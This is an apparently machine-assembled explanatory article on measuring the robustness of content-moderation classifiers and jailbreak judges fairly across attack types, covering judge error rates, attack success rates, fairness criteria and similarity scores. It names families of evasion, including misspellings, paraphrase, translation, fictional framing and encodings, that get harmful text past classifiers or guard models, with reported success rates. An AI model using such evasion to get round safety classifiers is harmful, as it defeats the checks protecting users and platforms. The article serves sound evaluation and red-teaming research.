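# Are robustness tests of content-moderation classifiers fair across attack types?

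## What would make a robustness evaluation neutral between attack types?

A moderation classifier is a model that labels a text harmful or harmless under a stated policy. Online platforms run these classifiers on users' posts, and companies that serve chat models run them on the requests a model receives and the answers it gives. People who want a harmful text to get through have reason to disguise it, for example by misspelling key words or translating the text. Developers and researchers therefore run robustness evaluations, in which they alter texts on purpose and measure how often the classifier, or the chat model behind it, still handles them correctly. An attack type is a family of methods that change a text, or a model's output, in a similar way.

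A robustness evaluation is neutral between attack types when scoring errors cannot favor one type over another, or can do so only to a small and known extent. This matters because results tend to be reported as one success rate per attack type, which readers use to rank the types. Suppose misspelling succeeds 27% of the time and rewriting 48%. Rewriting may be the greater danger, but the two attacks produce different texts, and if the scoring errs more often on one kind of text than the other, part of the gap comes from the test.

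### The tested classifier and the judge

Such an evaluation can test a moderation classifier itself. *LionGuard 2* (2025) presents a multilingual classifier and tests it on noisy input. Its developers made five copies of each text in a test set in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and randomly changed the capitals, punctuation and spelling in the copies. The classifier's F1 score, which measures how well it identifies harmful texts on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 87.1 to 85.6, while that of OpenAI's moderation model fell from 64.0 to 52.2. This design needs no second model to mark the results, because each copy keeps the label of its original.

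In tests of chat models, by contrast, each attack produces a new answer that nobody has labelled in advance, and there may be thousands of them. Testers usually have another classifier or language model, called a judge, score these answers. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, describes two families of judge, safety classifiers trained for the job and ordinary chat models prompted to act as graders. The trained family includes Llama Guard, which operators also use to screen live traffic, so the same model can be the system being tested in one study and the judge in another.

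*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails for chat models, distinguishes the guardrail from the judge. The guardrail returns "allow" or "block", and the judge returns true or false on whether the answer meets the harmful objective. An attack on a guarded system succeeds only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the judge returns true. For a guardrail that screens requests, the logs show what share of attacks get past it, but the measured share that end in a harmful answer depends on the judge. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that using a guard classifier's verdicts to measure success inflated the apparent success of encoding and code attacks by 41 to 68 per cent, because such classifiers flag harmful intent as well as harmful content.

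### From one request to a rate

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chat model will help someone set up a phishing website. In the notation of *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the plain request is the base prompt P. The tester applies an alteration τ, such as a translation, and sends τ(P) to the target system L, which returns an output R = L(τ(P)). The judge J receives R and the original request P, not τ(P), and returns 1 if the output achieves the harmful goal and 0 if it does not. A tester who makes several attempts at the same request needs a rule for combining the verdicts into one, such as counting a single success as enough. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved, so the phishing request adds one goal to the total however many attempts the tester made. Chouldechova and colleagues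 find the name misleading because it suggests a share of attacks.

The tester ultimately cares about s, not J, where s = 1 if an answer is truly harmful under the policy and s = 0 if it is not. In the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues, s is an "oracle", comparable to an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks a written policy, and testers generally cannot observe it directly. The closest substitute is a reference label, which a human assigns carefully under a written policy.

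The framework, adapted from measurement theory in the social sciences, leads from a goal to a number through four levels. The first is a loose aim, such as finding out whether a system is safe. *Systematization* turns the aim into a probabilistic threat model, which consists of the success criterion s, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works (for example, whether the attacker may develop the attack on the target system itself or only on another model). *Operationalization* makes this testable by replacing s with a judge J and the distribution with a finite list of base prompts. *Execution* then yields the observed rate, which is an estimate of the attack success probability α, defined by s rather than J.

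Mistakes can enter at each step. A team could define harm in a precise but useless way, such as any answer containing the word "hibiscus", and measure it flawlessly. The prompts may also not fit the goals. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a 2024 study. They found that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly would not in two, while the other seven were borderline.

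Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing two rates requires conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that each rate accurately measures its quantity. A clinical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would lack coherence whatever its sample size. Neutrality between attack types is mostly a matter of validity. Using the same prompts, settings and judge for every attack does not guarantee neutrality, because, as Chouldechova and colleagues stress, the results can still mislead if the judge's error rates vary with the attack method.

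### What the attacks change

Wang and colleagues sort attacks mainly by how someone makes them, such as by hand, by automated optimization, or with the help of another language model. Sorting them by their effect on the text is more useful for judging neutrality. Optimization can produce an unreadable string at the end of a request, but it can also produce fluent prose, and there is no reason to expect a classifier to handle the two alike.

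Character-level attacks alter spelling, spacing and punctuation. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of automatic moderation on the streaming site Twitch, lists several, including added spaces, symbols in place of letters, and respellings that keep the sound of a word. Word-level attacks replace individual words with others of similar meaning. Sentence-level attacks reword the whole text and may keep almost none of the original words. Other attacks translate some or all of the text into another language. Fictional framing puts a story around the harmful content but leaves the content roughly unchanged. Some attacks mainly change a language model's answer, making it longer or shorter than usual or putting it in an unusual format such as program code or an encoding.

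A classifier that screens requests processes text containing all of these changes, but a judge that scores answers processes only what carries over into the answer. A misspelled request may well get a reply in ordinary spelling, whereas a request inside a story will often get a story in return. An attack type can therefore be hard for the tested classifier and easy for the judge, or the other way round.

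### The definition

In a hypothetical test, each attack type has 100 goals, each goal gets one attempt, and the true label of every answer is known.

| Attack type | True label | Scored harmful | Scored harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | harmful | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Rewriting | harmless | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Misspelling | harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Misspelling | harmless | 18 | 72 | 90 |

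For rewriting, the true positive rate is the share of harmful texts that the judge scores harmful, which is 36 of 40, or 0.90. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it scores harmful, which is 12 of 60, or 0.20. Precision is the share of texts scored harmful that are harmful, which is 36 of 48, or 0.75. The measured attack success rate is 48 per cent, although only 40 per cent of the texts were harmful.

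Real judges can be much further off. Gao compared four of them with the majority votes of three human annotators on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task had a true positive rate of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835. Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model used as a judge, scored 0.174 and 0.940 on the same measures. These figures imply that the annotators called about 45 per cent of the answers harmful, the classifier about 53 per cent and the chat model about 8 per cent. They are a poor guide to the best judges of 2026, because the models are small and from an earlier generation, and Gao did not tune their prompts. They also can't be used to assess neutrality between attack types, because Gao did not break the errors down by attack method.

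For that one needs a further variable. Let A stand for the attack type that produced a text. An evaluation is neutral if, for each true label s, the probability of a harmful verdict is the same for every attack type:

P(J = 1 | s, A = a) = P(J = 1 | s, A = b), for s = 0 and s = 1 and for all attack types a and b,

within a tolerance that the tester states in advance. For s = 1 the condition equates true positive rates, and for s = 0 it equates false positive rates. A comparison needs both, since the attack success rate counts every harmful verdict, right or wrong. The judge in the table satisfies the condition exactly, with 0.90 and 0.20 for both attack types. Its precision is nevertheless 0.75 for rewriting and 0.33 for misspelling, simply because misspelling left fewer harmful answers to find. Equal precision is therefore the wrong test of neutrality.

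If the tolerance lets both rates differ by up to five points between attack types, two equally effective attacks, each given one attempt per goal, can show success rates five points apart. A reported gap of four points would then not be enough to rank one attack above another.

When a classifier is being tested, the condition applies to whatever is used to score it, not to the classifier itself. In a test like that of *LionGuard 2*, this is the label that each copy inherits from its original. If the classifier catches misspelled threats but misses translated ones, that difference is the test's finding.

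Psychometricians have long called this condition measurement invariance. Two people of equal ability should have the same chance of each score on a test, whichever group they belong to. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, credits the definition to Mellenbergh and writes it as F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), which means that, given the trait w that the test measures, the distribution of the score x does not depend on the group characteristic v. If x is the verdict, w the true label and v the attack type, this is neutrality with a tolerance of zero. Meredith assumes that w and v are not independent, so his definition is meant for groups that may differ in the trait itself. He also warns that a test that is invariant between the sexes may not be invariant when the groups are further divided by age. Similarly, a judge that errs equally on character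 edits and rewrites overall may err unequally on added spaces and phonetic respellings.

Some psychometric methods are already used in AI evaluation. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies psychometric models to language-model judges, but leaves for future work the analysis of differential item functioning, the standard way to find test items that behave differently across groups.

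The same condition appears in fairness research. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) define *equalized odds* as a predictor's prediction being independent of a protected attribute, such as race, conditional on the true outcome. For yes-or-no predictions, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Their weaker criterion, *equal opportunity*, requires only equal true positive rates. It is too weak here because it ignores false positives. If the judge mistakes nonsense drawn out by one attack type for harm, that attack type could appear more successful than it is and the evaluation could still meet the criterion.

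Hardt and colleagues call their criterion oblivious, meaning that it depends only on the joint statistics of outcome, prediction and attribute. A tester can therefore check a judge without knowing how it works, but this also limits what the tester can learn. Suppose rewriting yields mostly borderline harmful answers and translation mostly blatant ones. A judge that misses borderline cases will then have a lower true positive rate for rewriting, even if it does not react to the rewriting itself. This still distorts the comparison, and the definition rightly counts the evaluation as not neutral. But the tester cannot tell from the rates alone whether to look for a better judge of borderline cases or a judge less sensitive to style.

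A neutral test should not be expected to give every attack type the same success rate, because attack types differ in effect. Hardt and colleagues reject the corresponding demand in fairness, demographic parity, under which every group must receive positive decisions at the same rate. That requirement rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups differ in the true outcome. Perplexity filters block text to which a language model assigns a low probability, so they work against unreadable strings but, as Wang and colleagues note, against little else. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put a guard model around Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model. The guard cut the success rate of an automated search through combinations of fluent framing sentences from 0.74 to 0.03. An attacker model that rewrote its own prompts succeeded against the guard at a rate of 0.19,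 with a thirtieth of the search budget. If the scoring erred equally on both attacks, the higher rate reflects a real weakness of the guard, and a neutral evaluation should report it.

A judge can also be neutral without being accurate. One that calls every text harmful has both rates at 1 for every attack type, so it is neutral but useless. Even the reasonably accurate judge in the table shrinks a true gap of 30 points between the attack types to 21 points in the success rates.

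### Where neutrality can fail

It can fail in the altered texts, in the scoring, and in the counting of attempts.

An alteration may change a text's true label while the test keeps the old one. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), experts compared sentences with paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini and rated the paraphrases of the more sensitive sentences as milder. A classifier that lets such a paraphrase through may be right, but the test will still record an error. Other edits destroy content. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) tests a detector of harmful dialogue. Deleting 30 per cent of the characters lowered the detector's F1 score by 9.6 per cent, which the paper links to lost information, while putting half of the Chinese content words into Roman letters lowered it by only 0.2 per cent.

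Scoring is unfair if the judge's errors depend on a feature that one attack type produces more often than another. Answer length may be such a feature. HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of attacks on chat models, reported that measured success fell as the target's answers grew longer. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that extra words at the end can often make a harmful answer harmless, and suspect that the judge's error rates vary with length. If they are right, an attack type that produces long answers will look weaker than it is.

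The formal condition applies to one verdict at a time, so it does not cover how many attempts each attack type gets. A judge can satisfy it exactly even when one attack type gets a single try at each goal and another gets several hundred tries and needs only one success. The two success rates then estimate different quantities, and improving the judge will not make them comparable.

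## How do unequal scoring errors distort a comparison of attacks?

The distortion depends on each attack type's true success rate α and on the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on the answers that attack type produces.

### The expected measured rate

Suppose an attack gets one attempt at each goal. Harmful answers make up a share α of the total, and the judge catches a share TPR of them, which adds TPR × α to the measured success rate. Harmless answers make up the remaining 1 − α, and the judge wrongly flags a share FPR of them, which adds FPR × (1 − α). So on average, over many repetitions of the test,

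measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

For rewriting in the earlier hypothetical test, this gives 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.48.

Epidemiologists use the same formula for imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 per cent) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. After correction for the test's errors, the estimated share with HIV is 2.4 per cent, which would mean that more than half of the positive results were false. The estimate is rough because the false positive rate came from only 32 people without HIV.

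Subtracting α from the measured rate gives the bias:

bias = FPR × (1 − α) − (1 − TPR) × α.

False positives raise the measured rate and misses lower it, so the same judge can overstate or understate the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this with a judge whose TPR is 0.90 and whose FPR is 0.30. Its errors cancel when the true rate, α, is 0.75, but it overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. False positives matter most when harm is rare, a problem that *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) examines for content moderation. If 1 per cent of posts break a policy, a labelling model with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 will flag about 5.9 per cent.

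If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on two attack types, a and b, then

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × (α<sub>a</sub> − α<sub>b</sub>).

Shared errors therefore shrink the gap but keep its direction, as long as TPR exceeds FPR, so a true gap of 30 points became 21 in the hypothetical test. Statisticians call the factor TPR − FPR Youden's index. The evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) misses 16.4 per cent of hazardous answers and flags 37.9 per cent of safe ones, so on average it would shrink a gap to less than half its size. The benchmark grades systems against a fixed reference to offset some of this shared error, but its documentation warns that the error may vary across attacks, in which case it would not cancel.

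Shared errors also distort ratios. In the hypothetical test, rewriting truly succeeded four times as often as misspelling, but its measured rate was only 1.8 times as high. The measured ratio stays close to the true one if the judge misses harm equally often for both attacks and almost never produces a false positive. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) relies on this argument for a judge whose false-positive rate was at most 1.5 per cent. The argument weakens when the true success rates are only a few per cent, because even a few false positives then make up a large share of the measured successes.

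### Why equal accuracy is not enough

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two target systems, A and B. Each actually produces a harmful answer half the time, and the judge scores 80 per cent of each system's answers correctly. But the expected measured rates of harmful answers are 46 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B, so B looks less safe even though the two are equally safe.

The judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) can be calculated from these figures. Accuracy is TPR × α + (1 − FPR) × (1 − α), so when α = 0.5 and accuracy is 0.8, TPR − FPR = 0.6. At this α, the measured rate is half of TPR + FPR, so TPR + FPR is 0.92 for A and 1.20 for B. Solving the two equations for each system gives the rates in this table, which assumes 100 answers from each system.

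| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Harmful answers caught | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Misses plus false positives | 12 + 8 = 20 | 5 + 15 = 20 |
| Answers scored harmful | 46 | 60 |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system. Its accuracy depends on the sum of misses and false positives, while its bias depends on the difference between them. On A it makes four more misses than false positives, and on B it makes ten more false positives than misses. Testing more prompts would reduce the random variation around 0.46 and 0.60 but would not make the two figures converge.

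Youden's index does not reveal the problem either, since it is 0.6 for both systems. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) recommends reporting the index separately for each model compared and treating a large difference as a warning. He adds that the lack of a clear difference is necessary but not sufficient for assuming that the judge treats the models alike, as this example shows.

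Chouldechova and colleagues also caution against relying on equal AUC. AUC measures how reliably a judge scores harmful answers above harmless ones. Many judges flag every answer that scores above a cutoff. If an attack's style raises the scores of all its answers by the same amount, their ranking does not change, so the AUC stays the same. But more answers of both kinds pass the cutoff, so TPR and FPR both rise.

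Accuracy limits the distortion, because the bias in an attack's measured success rate cannot exceed the share of answers the judge gets wrong. If the judge's accuracy is 0.8 on each of two equally effective attacks, scoring errors could create a gap of up to 40 points between them. At 0.98, the gap could be at most 4 points. A tester using this limit must measure accuracy on each attack separately, since a high average can hide low accuracy on one of them.

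### Differences between systems and between attacks

The same algebra applies whether A and B are two systems or two attack types, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a judge's error rates can differ in both cases. For systems, they cite Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, who reported in 2024 that two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for harm. Such false positives were rare on other models. A judge can therefore have equal error rates across attack types on every system and still rank the systems misleadingly.

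Mei and colleagues found in 2024 that common judges wrongly count some hallucinated answers as successful attacks. Citing this result, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks which add unreadable strings to a request may produce more of these answers, and so more false positives. This is a plausible conjecture, not a measurement. They also mention a smaller case from 2023, in which Huang and colleagues filtered out answers consisting only of special tokens after noticing that their judge flagged them.

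When two attacks have the same true success rate, the measured gap between them is

α × (TPR<sub>a</sub> − TPR<sub>b</sub>) + (1 − α) × (FPR<sub>a</sub> − FPR<sub>b</sub>).

The weights α and 1 − α determine which kind of error matters more. If a system is well defended and both attacks succeed 5 per cent of the time, a difference in FPR counts 19 times as much as an equal difference in TPR. The difference in TPR dominates when both attacks nearly always succeed.

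Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that unequal errors can reverse the ranking of attacks when their true success rates differ. Suppose translation truly succeeds 55 per cent of the time and rewriting 40 per cent. If the judge has system A's error rates from the table on the translated attacks and system B's on the rewritten ones, it will measure 49 per cent for translation and 54 per cent for rewriting. With these error rates, translation's true success rate would have to be more than 23 points higher than rewriting's for translation to score higher in the test.

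Fiedler found a reversal in real data, though he compared models rather than attacks. He had language models judge two other models' answers to exam-style questions. The two models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, one judge, Mistral Large, had a Youden's index of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. A comparison that corrected for judge error but assumed the same error rates for both models gave a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive.

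### Why unequal precision does not prove bias

In terms of the same three numbers,

precision = TPR × α / (TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)).

A judge's precision depends on the attack's true success rate, α, as well as on the judge, which is why the neutral judge in the hypothetical test had unequal precision. Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 on two attacks, one of which succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Out of 100 answers to the stronger attack, the judge flags 45 harmful and 5 harmless ones, so its precision is 0.9. Out of 100 answers to the weaker attack, it flags 9 harmful and 9 harmless ones, so its precision is 0.5.

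The measured rates in this example are 0.50 and 0.18. The rate for the stronger attack is correct only because five misses offset five false positives. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues warn that a judge may still be wrong when the overall attack success rate it measures matches the rate from reference labels. They also note that disagreement between two judges does not by itself show which one is wrong, or whether they are applying different definitions of success.

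A judge can have equal precision on two attacks and still bias the comparison between them. Suppose both attacks succeed half of the time. If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 on the first attack, and a TPR of 0.45 and an FPR of 0.05 on the second, its precision is 0.9 on both. But the measured success rates are 0.50 for the first attack and 0.25 for the second.

Some tests use the judge's precision to adjust their results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) multiplies each attack's measured success rate by the judge's precision to remove false positives. With one attempt per goal, the product is TPR × α, which still leaves out harm the judge missed. A tester also cannot apply the precision found for one attack to another with a different true success rate.

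### The incompatibility results

In general, a judge cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates across attacks when their true success rates differ. Researchers proved results of this kind during a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be correct for both groups.

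Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that both sides could be right. She calls Northpointe's criterion *predictive parity*, which means equal precision, and ProPublica's *error rate balance*, which means equal false positive and false negative rates. With TPR written for one minus the false negative rate, her equation is

FPR = α / (1 − α) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR,

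where α is the share of a group that reoffends. In the data from Broward County, Florida, that share was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If precision is equal and α is not, then FPR and TPR cannot both be equal. The only exception for a tool that catches anyone at all is one with no false positives.

Here the groups are attack types, and α is each attack's true success rate. In the last section's terms, error rate balance is neutrality with zero tolerance. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.9 on both attacks in the example with success rates of 50 and 10 per cent. To reach a precision of 0.9 on both, it would need an FPR of 0.10 on the stronger attack and about 0.01 on the weaker one. Equal precision would therefore require the judge to misclassify harmless answers at different rates depending on the attack.

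Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. They consider three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the cases in each group that receive a score of, say, 0.7, 70 per cent are truly positive.
- *Balance for the positive class*: truly positive cases have the same average score in every group.
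- *Balance for the negative class*: truly negative cases have the same average score in every group.

All three conditions can hold together only if the attacks have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. For each attack, let α be the share of answers that are harmful, y the average score of harmful answers, and x the average score of harmless ones. Calibration makes the average score over all answers equal to α, so α = y × α + x × (1 − α). If two attacks share the same x and y but differ in α, this equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means the judge is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

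Testers compare attacks because they expect success rates to differ, and no judge is perfect, so they have to choose between the criteria. Their choice depends on the claim they want to make, whereas in criminal justice the choice is hard because each criterion reflects a reasonable idea of what defendants are owed.

### Which error rates each claim requires

| Claim | What to compare |
|---|---|
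| Attack a succeeds more often than attack b on one system | TPR and FPR on that system's answers to a and to b |
| System A is less safe than system B under one attack | TPR and FPR on the two systems' answers to that attack |
| A defense makes an attack less effective | TPR and FPR on answers with and without the defense |
| Attack a leads attack b by more on system A than on system B | TPR and FPR for all four pairs of attack and system |
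| The judge misses harm equally often for both attacks | TPR for each attack |
| A flagged answer is equally likely to be harmful for both attacks | Precision for each attack |

Precision is the right measure for someone who acts on the flagged answers, such as a moderator who reviews them by hand. In the example above, half of the answers flagged for the weaker attack would waste the moderator's time, even though the comparison favored neither attack.

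The claims about success rates need both TPR and FPR, measured separately for each side of the comparison. Edwards and colleagues likewise say that, when comparing disease rates between groups, a single overall TPR and FPR are enough only if the errors do not depend on the group. Pooling answers from several systems can support a claim about which attack succeeds more often across the pool, but not about any one system. A judge might overestimate the success of translation attacks on one system and underestimate it by the same amount on another. Its pooled error rates would then look neutral even though its ranking of the attacks was wrong on both systems.

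## Do measures of semantic robustness favour some kinds of edit?

Semantic robustness is the degree to which a classifier's verdict stays the same when a text's wording changes but its meaning does not. To measure it, testers alter labelled texts, give each altered copy the same label as its original, and compare the classifier's verdicts on the two versions. They have to choose how to score changed verdicts and how to decide whether an altered text has kept its meaning. Either choice can make a classifier look weaker against one kind of edit than another, even when it handles both equally well.

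### Counting changed verdicts

Let d be the share of texts whose verdict an edit changes from harmful to harmless, and u the share whose verdict it changes from harmless to harmful. The share of verdicts that flip is d + u. When d and u are counted over truly harmful texts only, the fall in recall (the true positive rate) is d − u. Some testers instead compare the average verdict or the average score before and after the edit.

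Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, define robustness error as a difference of averages:

f = |E(C(X)) − E(C(X\*))|,

where C is the verdict (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), X the original texts, X\* the altered ones and E the average. Since each verdict is 0 or 1, each average is just the share of texts flagged, and f equals |d − u|. Flips in opposite directions therefore cancel. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. Before the edit, a classifier flags 80 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. Afterwards it flags 60 and 30. It flags 90 texts both times, so f is zero, although at least 40 verdicts have changed and the number of errors has risen from 30 to 70.

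Using only harmful texts prevents misses and false positives from cancelling out, but other cancelling can still occur. In this invented example, a classifier labels three versions of each of 100 harmful texts.

| | Misspelling | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the edit | 60 | 60 |
| Verdict drops to harmless | 15 | 20 |
| Verdict rises to harmful | 1 | 14 |
| Flagged after the edit | 46 | 54 |
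| Share of verdicts that flip | 16% | 34% |
| Fall in recall | 14 points | 6 points |
| Share of flagged texts that get through | 25% | 33% |

Misspelling does more than twice as much damage as paraphrase when measured by the fall in recall, but less than half as much when measured by the share of flagged texts that get through after editing. Both figures are correct. The fall in recall shows how much more harmful content a platform would miss if all harmful posts were altered. The share of flagged texts that get through is a better guide to how likely someone whose post was blocked is to get it through by editing it. However, it counts only texts that go from flagged to unflagged, not the reverse, so even random variation around the classifier's cutoff registers as a loss.

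Cancelling is probably more common with paraphrases than with misspellings. A paraphrase may state outright an insult that the original only hinted at, whereas a misspelling seldom makes a text look worse. If so, a difference of averages overstates classifiers' robustness to paraphrases more than their robustness to misspellings. Testers can avoid the problem by reporting d and u separately.

The change in average score can also be a poor guide to how many texts an edit gets past the classifier. With a cutoff of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a drop from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the verdict, but a drop from 0.98 to 0.60 does not. An edit that lowers every score slightly can therefore let many borderline texts through while hardly moving the average, whereas one that lowers the scores of blatant violations can move the average a lot without letting any through.

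### Four moderation services and two rewrites

Achara and Chhabra tested moderation services from OpenAI and Clarifai, and two from Google (Perspective and the moderation service in Cloud Natural Language). They altered online comments either by translating one sentence of each comment into German and back into English (back-translation) or by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI chat model, to rewrite the comment. Across the services and five sets of comments, back-translation produced changes of 1.3 to 6.4 per cent, and rewriting produced changes of 5.4 to 31.8 per cent. Rewriting caused the larger change in every comparison.

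The heading over these figures, "Moderation Change", could refer to either the formula or the share of flips. The difference matters most for Google's Cloud service, where rewriting had a similar effect on comments first classed as safe and those first classed as unsafe. If the figures were calculated with the formula, they may understate how unstable that service was.

How robust a classifier appears also depends on the denominator. After rewriting, 65 per cent of the Reddit comments that OpenAI's service had previously flagged got through. The overall figures list the same test as a change of 20 per cent, because that percentage is a share of all comments, including the many that the service had never flagged.

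These results don't establish that rewriting is worse than back-translation as a kind of edit, because back-translation changed only one sentence per comment, while GPT-3.5 Turbo could change the whole comment. A fair comparison would hold the amount of rewriting constant or report results for several amounts. The results also depend on the cutoff. Achara and Chhabra used 0.5 for three of the services, although Perspective's developers recommend 0.7 or higher. The OpenAI model they tested, text-moderation-007, belongs to an earlier generation, so the percentages are out of date.

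### A score that depends on spelling

Counting flips treats a one-letter typo and a complete rewrite alike. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, wanted a measure that also reflects how much of the original survives. Their benchmark, BODEGA, covers attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation, and they later extended it to Google's Gemma models of 2024. For each text they multiply three numbers:

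BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Confusion is 1 if the verdict changed and 0 otherwise. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to estimate how closely two sentences agree in meaning. Character similarity is 1 − L / N, where L is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, and N is the length of the longer text. An attack's overall score is the average over all texts, with failed attempts counting as zero.

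Suppose a faithful paraphrase and a small spelling change each fool a classifier on half of the texts. The paraphrase has a semantic similarity of 0.90 but a character similarity of only 0.40, because it uses different words. The spelling change has a semantic similarity of 0.85 and a character similarity of 0.98. If the score is the success rate multiplied by both similarities, the paraphrase scores 0.5 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.18 and the spelling change scores 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.98 = 0.42. The spelling change scores more than twice as high, although the paraphrase fools the classifier just as often and keeps slightly more of the meaning.

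Przybyła and colleagues include the character factor to give credit to edits that rely on visual resemblance, such as replacing a letter with a similar-looking symbol. That is sensible if the aim is to find edits that nobody would notice. But people who read a harmful post see only the altered version, so its distance from an earlier draft makes no difference to them. A test of semantic robustness is also supposed to change the wording, so the character factor penalises the edits that the test is meant to study.

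The factor visibly affects the published results. The benchmark's eight attacks included SCPN, a 2018 paraphrasing model, and DeepWordBug, which alters individual characters. The figures below are averages over four classifiers. The last column, which is not part of BODEGA, is the product of only the share of changed verdicts and the semantic similarity.

| Task | Attack | Verdicts changed | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | BODEGA score | Without the character factor |
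|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | SCPN | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Fact checking | DeepWordBug | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Propaganda | SCPN | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Propaganda | DeepWordBug | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The paraphraser changed about twice as many verdicts as the character attack on both tasks, yet its BODEGA score was far lower. Removing the character factor from the score shrinks the gap on fact checking and eliminates it on propaganda. The rest of the paraphraser's penalty comes from its low semantic similarity, and may well be deserved, because a model of that age often garbles what it rewrites. A good modern paraphraser would lose less for semantic similarity, but the character factor would lower its score just as much.

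The same bias affects comparisons of classifiers. Przybyła and colleagues rate each classifier's vulnerability by the highest BODEGA score that any attack achieves against it. On this scale, a classifier that fails mainly on paraphrases will appear more robust than one that fails equally often on typos.

A high character similarity score also doesn't guarantee that the original label still applies. Przybyła and colleagues read 80 of the highest-scoring altered texts from one pairing of attack and classifier, 20 for each of four tasks. In 14 of them, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. One edit made a true claim false by changing a single character in a film's release date, from 1986 to 1987, so the classifier's new label may have been correct. The researchers suggest weighting the factors differently for different kinds of text, but point out that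 finding the right weights would require a study with human annotators.

### What embeddings capture and miss

Many tests leave spelling aside and compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a word or a text, in such a way that items with related meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

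cos θ = u · v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Since the measure does not depend on shared letters, it can accept a paraphrase that character similarity would reject. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, cite correlations with human similarity ratings of 0.78 for one widely used sentence encoder and 0.87 for a version of the language model BERT.

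Those correlations come from ordinary pairs of sentences, and a measure that works well on average can still work badly on the texts an attack selects. An attack searches through many candidates for one that stays above the similarity threshold and changes the verdict. Reversing a text's meaning is one of the easiest ways to change the verdict, so the search will tend to find reversals that the embedding doesn't capture.

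Negation is a weak point for these measures. Deleting "not" from "You should not threaten him" turns a warning into an incitement. The topic and nearly all the words stay the same, so an embedding that mostly reflects topic and vocabulary will barely change. Character similarity also stays high, at 0.85. Opposites cause similar trouble because they appear in the same contexts, as "gripping" and "dull" do in film reviews. Some attacks use embeddings adjusted to push opposites apart, but Morris and colleagues print examples in which such an attack still changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and "beautifully" to "terribly".

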